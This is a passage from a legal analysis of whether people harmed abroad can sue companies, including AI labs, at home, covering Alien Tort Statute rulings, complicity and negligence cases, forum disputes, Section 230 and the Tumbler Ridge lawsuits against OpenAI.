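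Even so, the Court left judges some room to recognise new claims. A claim had to rest on a rule of international law about as precise and widely accepted as the rules against three offences familiar in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise of safe passage). Judges also had to consider whether recognising the claim was wise, especially for foreign relations. Álvarez-Machain lost because no sufficiently precise rule prohibited his detention, which lasted less than a day.

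In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell companies of helping the Nigerian military attack protesters in the Ogoni region. The claimants and the companies were foreign, and the violence took place in Nigeria. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality and dismissed the case. Later claimants had to show that their claims "touch and concern" the United States strongly enough to overcome the presumption.

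In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that foreign corporations cannot be sued under the ATS. Victims of terrorist attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories had alleged that the Jordanian bank helped to finance the attackers, partly through its New York branch, and Jordan's government had objected to the lawsuit.

American companies could still be sued, but *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) made this harder. The claimants said that traffickers had taken them from Mali as children and forced them to work on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire. They sued Nestlé's US company and Cargill, which bought cocoa from such farms and gave the farms money and equipment. The companies had allegedly made the important decisions in the United States, but the Court held that "general corporate activity" there was not enough to support the suit.

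After these rulings a claimant needed an American defendant and specific misconduct on American soil. The claimants against Cisco alleged both.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The claimants were followers of Falun Gong and relatives of followers who had disappeared. The Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. The case ended before trial, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true. Justice Sotomayor set out the allegations in her dissent in the US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

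According to the complaint, the Party wanted a national system, the "Golden Shield", to track Falun Gong believers online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the Party invited American companies to propose designs. The complaint also alleges that Cisco's chief executive met China's president, that the company's internal files described Falun Gong practitioners as "viruses", and that its Chinese brochures advertised its technology as useful for the *douzheng*, the Party's term for a violent campaign against the movement.

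The Party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts. Engineers in the United States then allegedly built a system that identified individual believers from patterns in their internet use. Engineers in San Jose kept supporting and upgrading it, and Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. Chinese officials allegedly used stored information about relatives to threaten believers into renouncing their faith.

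The claimants sued Cisco in 2011, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2014. Their appeal then stalled while the Supreme Court decided *Jesner* and *Nestlé*, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* explains. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the case.

The Ninth Circuit's decision is still the best guide to the evidence that might make a technology supplier an accomplice. Jones Day's *US Litigation Risk From Rights Violations Abroad* (2023) identifies the allegations about Cisco's knowledge that persuaded the judges: that Chinese officials had told Cisco the project's goal was to eliminate Falun Gong, that the same goal appeared in Cisco's marketing and internal reports, and that shareholders had raised human rights concerns about the project. The court also found that Cisco had plausibly given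 "essential technical assistance", according to *Current Cases* by the Human Rights Law Foundation, one of the groups representing the claimants.

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Barrett wrote that courts may not create any new rights to sue under the ATS, whether against an accomplice or the torturer himself. Her first main reason was that ATS cases nearly always require a judge to examine serious accusations against a foreign government, which can damage foreign relations. Her second was that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress, so a court must hold back if it can find even one sound reason why Congress might not want the lawsuit, and she concluded that there will always be such a reason in ATS cases.

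Barrett found a second reason in the Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA) of 1991, which lets torture victims and the families of people killed unlawfully sue those responsible if they acted with a foreign government's authority. She reasoned that courts should not add a broader remedy when Congress had already written a narrower one.

One claimant, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the TVPA as accomplices to torture. The Court rejected that claim eight to one. The act applies to an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read this to mean causing someone to undergo it, whereas an accomplice may be several steps removed from the torturer. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with this result, though they dissented on the ATS.

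Sotomayor argued that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She pointed out that the text of the ATS does not mention the three historic offences either, so it was inconsistent to let courts hear claims about piracy but not genocide. She also denied that this lawsuit would harm foreign relations. Congress and successive administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not filed an objection, as it had in an earlier case. The Philippines and Papua New Guinea had urged American courts to hear ATS cases about abuses in their territory. She thought that a company that equips a torture chamber subjects people to torture under the TVPA.

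Her argument about foreign relations is persuasive on these facts, although the Trump administration had asked the Court to dismiss the lawsuit. Vladeck adds that the risk of diplomatic trouble is greatest when foreigners sue foreigners over events abroad, and that *Kiobel* had already excluded most of those cases. The majority's argument about Congress is harder to answer, since the Court had been refusing for decades to create new rights to sue under other laws. But Sotomayor pointed out that the *Sosa* judges knew this in 2004 when they left open the possibility of new claims.

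The ruling did not depend on how much Cisco knew or did, so a claimant with much better evidence against an AI lab would lose an ATS claim for the same reason.

### What the lawsuits achieved

For *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?*, Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle (2022) built a database of every ATS case that had led to a published court opinion. In a Transnational Litigation Blog post of the same title (2022), they explain that claimants seem to have collected only six awards, and those only in part. The claim that about 300 cases produced only six money judgments misstates their finding.

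| ATS cases from 1789 to June 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases with a published opinion | 300 |
| Judgments for the claimant | 52 |
| Money awards that no court later overturned | 25 |
| Money awards that claimants apparently collected, in part | 6 |
| Settlements before a judgment on the merits | 33 |

*Jean v. Dorelien* was one partial success, ending in a $4.3 million verdict in Florida in 2007. By 2009 the claimants had recovered between $580,000 and about $1 million, possibly from the defendant's lottery winnings, according to View From LL2's *Alien Tort Statute Cases Resulting in Plaintiff Victories* (2009).

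Settlements mattered more for companies, which were the defendants in more than half of the 33. Aceves counted cases under both the ATS and the TVPA and found about 29 settlements among roughly 350 lawsuits filed between 1980 and 2020. The parties disclosed the terms of only eleven, which ranged from $80,000 to $5.6 billion. Most claimants could not expect anything near the upper figure, because his sample includes the Holocaust-era lawsuits against banks, insurers and other companies, which had strong support from the US government. The true number of settlements may be higher, since some parties may have settled privately.

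Companies usually settled only after they had run out of procedural objections and a court had set a trial date. *Cisco* removes that pressure to settle, because a company can now get an ATS claim dismissed at the start. Claimants also lose the chance to demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. Many of the people Ewell and her colleagues interviewed valued this chance to expose wrongdoing more than the money.

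### What claimants can still try in the United States

The Court left open claims based on piracy, attacks on ambassadors or violations of safe conduct, but an attempt to extend such claims to other abuses has already failed. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis tortured at Abu Ghraib prison, after finding that CACI, a US military contractor, had conspired in the abuse. When CACI relied on *Cisco* to challenge the verdict, the men argued that its conduct was like piracy because it had sought profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond any foreign state's control. The appeals court rejected the comparison and threw out the verdict on 28 August 2026, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports.

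The TVPA still allows lawsuits against torturers and people who order torture. But the Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that it applies only to human beings. An AI lab therefore cannot be sued under it, and the lab's chief executive could be sued only for something much more direct than approving a sale. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road?* (2026) points to two other federal laws, on terrorism and human trafficking, that cover companies. Neither covers helping a police force arrest dissidents, unless the case also involves something like forced labour.

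Ordinary state tort law looks more promising. The claimants against Cisco also sued under state law for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and are now trying to revive those claims in the Ninth Circuit. They argue that the ATS still gives federal courts the power to hear a foreigner's tort claim if the tort also breached international law, even though the right to sue must now come from state law. Cisco replies that they raised this argument too late and that hearing the claims would exceed the courts' constitutional powers. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author has joined a brief supporting the claimants.

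If Cisco wins, claimants would have to bring such cases in state courts, where they could face other obstacles. In 2014 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a separate lawsuit by Chinese residents against Cisco, including the state-law claims. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that defended Cisco, he thought a ruling would interfere with US policy towards China, partly because Cisco had sold the equipment lawfully under US export rules.

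Congress could pass a law restoring the claims the Court ruled out. Paul Hoffman, the Cisco claimants' lawyer, called for this after the ruling, in Courthouse News' *Justices slam court doors on foreign torture claims*. The cases show that such a law would have to explicitly create a right to sue, name companies as possible defendants, cover people who aid and abet, and apply to injuries abroad. If it left out any of these, a court could read the omission as deliberate.

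### The BNP Paribas verdict

American courts sometimes apply another country's law, which can give claimants rights that US law does not. In October 2025, in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, a Manhattan jury found the French bank liable for helping Sudan's government commit human rights abuses between 1997 and 2011. It awarded three Sudanese refugees a total of about $21 million (Hon, 2026). The bank had handled transactions for the government. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions on Sudan and other countries, and paid a fine of nearly $9 billion.

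The jury decided the case under Swiss law because the bank had run much of its Sudanese business from Geneva. Swiss law makes an accomplice liable together with the main wrongdoer. In 2021 the court let the case continue because the refugees had alleged enough to show that the bank "knew or should have known" that it was helping to finance genocide, according to *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* by Hausfeld, one of the law firms representing them. A claimant can prove that a company should have known something without a document in which an executive admits knowing it.

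The verdict may still be overturned. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to set it aside in January 2026. The bank has appealed, and he has delayed thousands of similar claims. In *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas argues that the judge misread Swiss law. It says the trade it financed, in goods such as cotton, oil and grain, was allowed under Swiss and European rules and did not cause the refugees' injuries.

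The Swiss and US governments have both filed briefs supporting the bank. The Swiss government's view will be hard to dismiss because the dispute is about what Swiss law means. Banking associations have also asked the appeals court to rule that ordinary banking cannot make a bank liable for a government's crimes. Human rights groups, including ECCHR (2026), filed a brief for the refugees in August.

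Even if the refugees win, few people harmed by an American AI lab could use the same argument. A court would more likely apply the law of California, where the lab made its decisions, or of the country where the injury occurred. Swiss law would matter mainly for a lab that ran the relevant business from Switzerland.

### Criminal cases in France

France has used criminal law against its own companies. Victims there can join a criminal case as civil parties, and they can often get an investigating judge to open one even if prosecutors are reluctant.

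The most important ruling came from a case against Lafarge, a French cement company whose Syrian subsidiary paid Islamic State and other armed groups to keep a factory running during the civil war. In September 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, held that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knows that others are committing or about to commit such crimes and its help makes the crimes easier to commit. The company doesn't have to share their aim, so wanting only to protect its business is no defence. In January 2024 the court allowed the complicity charge against Lafarge to stand.

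That charge has moved more slowly than others arising from the same payments. In October 2022, Lafarge pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay $778 million. In November and December 2025, a Paris court tried it for financing terrorism, separately from the investigation into crimes against humanity.

Two French cases about surveillance technology are closer to AI. Amesys sold an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya in 2007. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, saying the authorities had used the system to find opponents, whom they then tortured. Nexa, a company with some of the same managers, later sold a similar system to Egypt. In 2021 investigating judges charged both companies with complicity in torture. In late 2022, eleven years after the complaint and with Amesys not yet tried, the Paris appeal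 court upheld the charges against Amesys but lifted those against Nexa.

These prosecutions show that a home state can punish a supplier for its part in a foreign government's abuses without that government's cooperation. But connecting a sale in one country to torture in another takes a long time. The United States has a criminal law against torture abroad by Americans, but prosecutors have used it only a handful of times, and never against a technology company.

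### Why general-purpose services are different

Cisco and Amesys allegedly supplied surveillance systems, but most AI models are general-purpose products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court made it much harder to treat the supplier of such a product as an accomplice.

On 1 January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act. Unlike the TVPA, that act expressly covers anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts to users.

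The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that an accomplice must have "consciously and culpably" taken part in the wrong to help it succeed. The platforms had treated Islamic State like any of their billions of users, and their algorithms matched content to people regardless of what it was. Failing to remove the group's accounts was not enough, because the companies had no separate legal duty to remove them. The relatives also had not linked the platforms to the nightclub attack in particular.

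The Court left some room for claims against suppliers, suggesting that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous. Its example was an older case in which a drug wholesaler sold a doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The makers were not liable just for continuing to supply the trade while knowing that some dealers broke the law.

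In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court interpreted a terrorism law, so the decision does not bind a state court hearing an assault claim. But the Court drew its test from general tort law, and a lab's lawyers would rely on that test.

### A police force as the customer

Suppose a foreign police force uses an American lab's model to find out who wrote anonymous posts criticising the government. Officers arrest and torture a journalist. She later reaches California and sues the lab under state law, claiming it was an accomplice.

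Whatever the lab sold, she must prove that the police wronged her. Torture is the safest basis for her claim, because the arrest may have been lawful where it happened. She must also show that the model helped the police find her. If the lab ran the model itself, its records might contain the officers' requests, and a California court could order it to produce them. If the police ran a copy on their own network, she might have no evidence unless an officer leaked it.

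In the first version of the case, the police have an ordinary subscription. Officers paste in posts and ask the model to compare writing styles or guess where the author lives. California courts usually require an accomplice to have known about the specific wrong, so the journalist would have to show that somebody at the lab knew this customer was hunting and torturing dissidents. Evidence that police forces sometimes misuse AI would not be enough. The lab would say it offered the police the same service as everyone else, probably under terms that prohibited this use.

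A computer processed the requests, but that probably does not mean the lab knew what they were for, since computers also processed the posts in *Taamneh*. Her case would be stronger if a safety employee had flagged the account and a manager had kept it open to protect the revenue. Even then, the lab could argue that it had merely failed to stop a customer.

In the second version, the police sign a custom contract. Their tender asks for a system to identify members of a banned opposition party. The lab's engineers train a version of the model on police files, connect it to the national identity database and fix it when it misses people. The journalist could use the tender to prove what the system was for, and the engineers' work to prove that the lab gave help ordinary customers do not get. These facts closely resemble the allegations the Ninth Circuit accepted against Cisco. She would still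 have to prove that the lab knew the police were likely to torture the people they found, perhaps by citing press reports, warnings by employees or the force's record.

A real contract would probably be less explicit. It might promise "public safety analytics" and never mention dissidents. The journalist would then have to prove the purpose from what the engineers saw, such as test data full of opposition members' names.

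Under the French approach, she would have much the same difficulty proving what the lab knew, but she would not need to show that it wanted anyone tortured. Under the "should have known" standard in the BNP Paribas case, even the subscription might be enough if the lab had ignored obvious warning signs.

The problem with the American rules is that they tie liability to how much special effort the supplier made. According to the complaint against Cisco, China needed a foreign company's engineers to design a system to identify believers. A police force with a capable general-purpose model may need no special engineering. It could get as much help from a monthly subscription as China allegedly got from years of custom work, and the journalist would have a weaker claim against the supplier.

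## Can people harmed abroad sue a company at home for negligence?

Negligence law gives people harmed abroad another way to sue a company in its home country. Carelessness is enough, so claimants need not prove that the company knew about an atrocity, as the claimants against Cisco had to. They must show that the company had a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure them (a duty of care), that it broke this duty, and that the breach injured them. When the harm happened abroad, companies usually deny that they owed any duty and argue that the case belongs in another country's courts.

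### How English courts came to hold parent companies responsible

Multinational companies usually operate abroad through subsidiaries, and a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiaries' wrongs. English courts have kept this protection, known as the corporate veil, but they have also held that a parent can owe its own duty of care to the people its subsidiary harms.

The leading case, *Chandler v Cape* (2012), took place entirely in England. Around 1960 David Chandler worked near London for a subsidiary of Cape, an asbestos company. He learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis, a lung disease. The subsidiary no longer existed and had no insurance that covered his illness, so he sued the parent. The Court of Appeal held that Cape owed him a duty of care for four reasons:

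- Cape and its subsidiary were in the same line of business.
- Cape knew more about the health risks, or should have.
- It knew, or should have known, that the subsidiary's way of working was unsafe.
- It should have foreseen that the subsidiary or its workers would rely on its greater knowledge.

Chandler received about £120,000.

*Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019) extended this reasoning to a foreign subsidiary and to people who did not work for it. In July 2015, 1,826 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a mining company based in London, and its subsidiary Konkola Copper Mines. They said that waste from a copper mine had poisoned the water they used for drinking, fishing and farming. The UK Supreme Court let the case continue in England. Lord Briggs wrote that ordinary negligence law applied, and that the answer depended on how far the parent had controlled, supervised or advised the subsidiary's operations.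 The court later drew four examples from this judgment. A parent may owe a duty if it:

- runs the harmful activity itself or jointly with the subsidiary
- gives bad advice, or issues a faulty policy for the whole group, which the subsidiary follows
- issues a policy and takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow it, such as training and inspections
- claims to supervise the subsidiary, even if it does not

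The villagers could keep Konkola in the same lawsuit because they were unlikely to get a fair chance in Zambia, where they could not afford to bring such a complex case. Vedanta and Konkola settled in January 2021 without admitting liability. By then there were 2,571 claimants.

*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) made it easier for claimants to get past the first stage. In 2015 about 42,500 people from two Nigerian communities sued Royal Dutch Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil pollution. Two lower courts ruled that the parent had no arguable duty of care. The Supreme Court reversed them in February 2021 because they had in effect held a trial on the evidence before Shell had to hand over its internal documents. In June 2025 a High Court judge decided several preliminary points and ruled that Shell could face claims over old pollution. The full trial was due in 2027, twelve years after the communities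 sued.

### Rulings against Shell, Nevsun and BHP

Four Nigerian farmers and the environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the Netherlands in 2008, also over oil spills. In January 2021 a Dutch appeal court held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for leaks in two villages. It also ordered the subsidiary and the parent company to make sure one pipeline had a leak detection system. The judges applied Nigerian law, which draws on English negligence law, and relied partly on *Vedanta*. In December 2022 Shell agreed to pay €15 million to three communities, without admitting liability.

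The Canadian case *Nevsun v Araya* (2020) was only partly about negligence. In November 2014 three Eritreans sued Nevsun, a mining company based in British Columbia, saying they had been conscripted and forced to work at its mine in Eritrea. Nevsun tried to move the case there, but British Columbia's courts refused because the men were unlikely to get a fair trial in Eritrea. In February 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held that they could also base claims directly on international law's prohibitions of slavery and forced labour. Nevsun settled that October for a confidential amount, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

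The largest case came from Brazil. In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the city of Mariana, killing 19 people and polluting a river all the way to the Atlantic. Samarco, a joint venture between the mining companies Vale and BHP, owned the dam. More than 200,000 claimants sued BHP in England in November 2018, and the group later grew to about 620,000, including businesses and local governments. A judge threw the case out in 2020 as unmanageable, but the Court of Appeal revived it in 2022.

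On 14 November 2025 the High Court in London held BHP liable under Brazilian law for a dam collapse. Justice O'Farrell found that BHP was responsible as a polluter regardless of fault, because it controlled Samarco and took part in operating the dam. She also found BHP negligent, because it should have foreseen the collapse and Samarco should have stopped raising the dam. She left the amount of compensation for a second trial, and BHP said it would appeal.

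| Case about harm abroad | Filed | Claimants | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vedanta v Lungowe* | July 2015 | 1,826, later 2,571 | Settled in January 2021 | Confidential |
| *Okpabi v Shell* | 2015 | About 42,500 at first | Court let the case continue in February 2021 | None by mid-2025 |
| Nigerian farmers against Shell (Netherlands) | 2008 | Four farmers and an environmental group | Subsidiary liable in January 2021; settled in December 2022 | €15 million |
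| *Nevsun v Araya* | November 2014 | Three at first | Settled in October 2020 | Confidential |
| Mariana dam claimants against BHP | November 2018 | More than 200,000, later about 620,000 | BHP liable in November 2025 | None by the date of the ruling |

Three of the five cases led to payment, all through settlements, between five and a half and fourteen years after the claimants sued. Only one of the amounts is public. Winning the argument over where to sue helps, because Vedanta and Nevsun both settled within two years of their Supreme Court defeats. But claimants need lawyers who can wait a decade for their fees. A person who loses money to a chatbot's bad advice would find it hard to hire one unless thousands of others had lost money in the same way.

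### When the lab runs the model itself

The corporate veil matters less for AI than for mining. Vedanta needed a company in Zambia to dig copper there, but an American lab can serve users in Zambia from its own computers. If the lab is careless in training the model or policing accounts, a claimant can sue it for its own conduct without linking it to a subsidiary.

Subsidiaries still matter in some cases. A user in Germany may have a contract with a lab's Irish company, and that company could say that its American parent made all the technical decisions. The parent would then find it hard to deny responsibility in an English court, because running the harmful activity is the first of the *Vedanta* examples. The last example, claiming to supervise, may also help claimants against labs, because labs publish rules for users and describe how they detect abuse. A claimant could argue that a lab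 had taken on a duty to do what it described.

This reasoning could discourage labs from reviewing suspicious conversations for abuse, because a court may later hold what they learn against them, and a lab that reviews nothing can say it did not know. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a careful company would have known, as the Court of Appeal did in *Chandler*. A lab could then not plead ignorance of a danger that other labs routinely checked for.

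Causation may be harder to prove than in a mining case. A burst dam destroys the houses below it whatever their owners do, but a model's answer usually causes harm only after someone acts on it. If a model tells a Kenyan patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine and she does, the link between the answer and her injury is fairly direct. But if a user asks a model for help and then attacks somebody else, the lab will say that the user caused the harm.

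### When a customer does the harm

Under English law, one person is rarely liable for another's wrongs, but there are exceptions, for example when the defendant controlled the wrongdoer or created the danger. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered whether a seller could be responsible for what happened after it sold something dangerous.

Khalil Mollah fell to his death in March 2018 while taking apart an oil tanker at a shipbreaking yard in Bangladesh. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK), a London company that had helped manage the ship and arrange its sale. The owner had sold the tanker for more than $16 million to a cash buyer, a dealer that buys old ships and sells them on for scrap. According to Begum, the high price and the small amount of fuel left on board showed that the ship could only be going to a yard in South Asia, where pay was low and conditions were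 notoriously dangerous. The contract required the buyer to choose a safe yard, but she said everyone involved knew the buyer would ignore that term.

Maran asked the court to dismiss the claim because it had no control over the yard and had never employed Mollah. The judges refused because they thought Maran had arguably helped to create the danger by sending the ship to Bangladesh. Lord Justice Coulson pointed out that a seller could make the clause effective by holding back part of the price until the ship reached a suitable yard. But the judges decided only that the claim was strong enough to go to trial, and they called it unusual.

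Suppose a lab sells a large volume of access to its voice model to a call centre with no visible business, which uses cloned voices to trick pensioners in other countries. The lab's terms prohibit fraud, but it never checks for it, even after banks complain about the calls. The pensioners could compare those terms to the safe-yard clause in Begum's case. Their argument would be better than Begum's in one respect, because the lab could have closed the account at any time, whereas Maran lost control of the tanker when it was sold.

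Maran allegedly knew the tanker's destination and the danger before the sale, but a lab with hundreds of millions of users cannot know in advance which of them will commit a crime. A duty is therefore more plausible once the lab has been warned about a particular customer than at the time of sale. Releasing an open-weight model is more like selling the tanker, because the lab can take care only before it releases the weights. A claimant would have to show that a specific danger was obvious at that point.

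### Suing a lab in the United States

American courts matter most for AI because most frontier labs have their headquarters in the United States. A foreigner can usually sue there without difficulty. Under the rule of general jurisdiction, a court can hear any claim against a company that is "at home" in its state, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a company is normally at home in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office.

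In *Daimler*, residents of Argentina accused the German carmaker's Argentine subsidiary of helping the military dictatorship kidnap and torture workers. They sued Daimler in California, where a US subsidiary sold many cars, and lost because Daimler itself was at home in Germany. A lab with its headquarters in San Francisco cannot use this defence in California, but the ruling would protect the Chinese lab DeepSeek if a Kenyan sued it in California over harm in Kenya.

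Keeping the case in the United States is much harder. Under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, a judge can dismiss a case that a court in another country is better placed to hear. The leading decision is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane made in Pennsylvania crashed in Scotland in 1976, killing six Scots. Their families' representative sued in the United States because American law was more favourable. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

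Under *Piper*, an American judge first asks whether an adequate foreign court is available. The judge then considers where the evidence and witnesses are, which country's law applies, and which community has the stronger interest in the case. A foreign claimant's choice of an American court carries less weight than an American's. Lower damages abroad are not normally a reason to keep the case, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is effectively no remedy.

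The best-known example is the Bhopal disaster. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India's government sued in New York on behalf of the victims and argued that its own courts could not handle the case. Judge John Keenan disagreed and dismissed the case in May 1986, on the condition that Union Carbide accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts. In February 1989 Union Carbide settled in India for $470 million, about a seventh of what the government had demanded.

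Few of the cases that American courts dismiss in this way reach trial abroad. The law professor David Robertson surveyed the lawyers involved and found in 1987 that fewer than 4 percent had. The figure is old, but the reason for it still applies. Claimants often settle for little money or give up when they have to start again abroad with new lawyers and smaller possible damages.

A claimant who wins abroad may have to return to the United States to collect. Texaco persuaded a New York court to send a pollution case to Ecuador, where judges later ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay billions of dollars. American courts then blocked the claimants' lawyer from profiting from the judgment because he had obtained it through fraud and bribery. California courts enforce most foreign judgments for money, so a lab would probably have to pay a judgment obtained without fraud or bribery.

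English courts have become somewhat more open to foreign claimants than American ones. While EU rules applied in the United Kingdom, English courts could not use forum non conveniens to turn away a case against a company based in England. They regained that power at the end of 2020, but must still consider whether claimants can get justice elsewhere. In *Limbu v Dyson* (2024) the Court of Appeal let 24 migrant workers sue in England over alleged forced labour at a Malaysian supplier's factories, partly because Dyson had managed its response from England.

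### Which country's law applies

A court in one country often has to apply another country's law, as the High Court in London did in the BHP case. Under European rules, courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. California's courts compare the interests of the places involved and apply the law of the one whose interests would suffer more if the court ignored its law.

*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) arose from a car crash in California that killed a Mexican man. Mexican law would have limited his family's compensation to less than $2,000. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the limit, reasoning that Mexico had adopted it to protect Mexican defendants and that the drivers were Californian. A foreign claimant suing a California AI lab could make the same argument against a limit on damages in her own country.

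A lab would rely on *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man breathed asbestos dust in Oklahoma and fell ill decades later in California. The court applied an Oklahoma law that ended his claim, because a state normally has the strongest interest in regulating conduct inside its borders. The lab would argue that the same reasoning favors applying the law of the country where the injury occurred. The claimant could reply that the important conduct, the lab's own decisions, took place in California.

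### User contracts and Section 230

Labs also try to limit lawsuits through their terms of use, which may require users to go to private arbitration or a particular court, and may cap what the lab has to pay. But the terms bind only users who agreed to them. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California refused to enforce a clause in the contract for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because the sign-up and chat screens had not made the terms conspicuous enough. Such clauses are even weaker against people who never used the model, like the pensioners who got calls from a cloned voice.

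Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected internet companies far more effectively. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The defence applies even when the harm happens abroad. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to claims over a terrorist attack in Paris.

Rohingya refugees faced these defences when they sued Meta, which owns Facebook, in California in December 2021. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, whose army killed thousands of them and drove hundreds of thousands into Bangladesh in 2017. The refugees sought more than $150 billion in a proposed class action (a case that a few people bring on behalf of many). They alleged that Facebook's algorithms had spread hatred against the Rohingya and that the company had negligently ignored years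 of warnings. To avoid Section 230, they asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no similar rule.

A federal judge dismissed the case because the refugees had filed more than four years after the violence, and California allows only two years for injury claims. The deadline is a serious problem for refugees, who may spend years in a camp before they learn what part a foreign company played. Section 230 was also a major obstacle because other people had written the posts.

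An AI lab has a much weaker claim to that protection. A chatbot's answer comes from the lab's own model, even if a user's question prompted it, so the lab can't easily describe the answer as somebody else's information. Senator Ron Wyden and former representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it should not cover generative AI. The lab would have a better argument if its model only repeated or summarised someone else's web page.

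### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The most important test of these rules for AI comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of her descriptions of gun violence. Its staff discussed calling the police, but the company decided not to. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

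The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March but soon withdrew the case. On 29 April, lawyers for Gebala and other victims' families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California instead. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that 30 more claimants joined around the start of September, bringing the total to 37. The claimants accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. *Taamneh* will make aiding and abetting hard to prove.

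The claimants moved their case to California mostly because they could recover more money there. In Mach (2026), *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, John Rice, one of their lawyers, says that parents in British Columbia can recover almost nothing for the death of a child, because the law mainly compensates for lost financial support. Canadian courts also limit damages for pain and suffering to about C$475,000, even for injuries as serious as Gebala's. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, have never exceeded C$1.5 million in a Canadian civil case. California has no general limit on damages for pain and suffering. *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (battlefordsNOW, 2026) reports that the claimants' American lawyer, Jay Edelson, has said they will probably seek more than US$1 billion. Edelson's firm also represented the Rohingya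 refugees.

British Columbia's government filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco in September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police about Van Rootselaar and that the company's leaders refused. Other claimants blame officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation.

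#### Where should the case be heard?

OpenAI has asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. It says that the victims, police officers, mental-health workers and school officials are all there, and that a Californian court cannot force them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues that the province's interest in the tragedy outweighs California's "generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state" (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

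These are strong arguments under *Piper*. Canada's courts are plainly adequate, so the claimants are in a weaker position than people from a country with corrupt or overloaded courts. Lower damages in Canada are not normally a reason to keep the case in California. Bhopal also shows that an American court can dismiss a case even when a foreign government wants it heard there.

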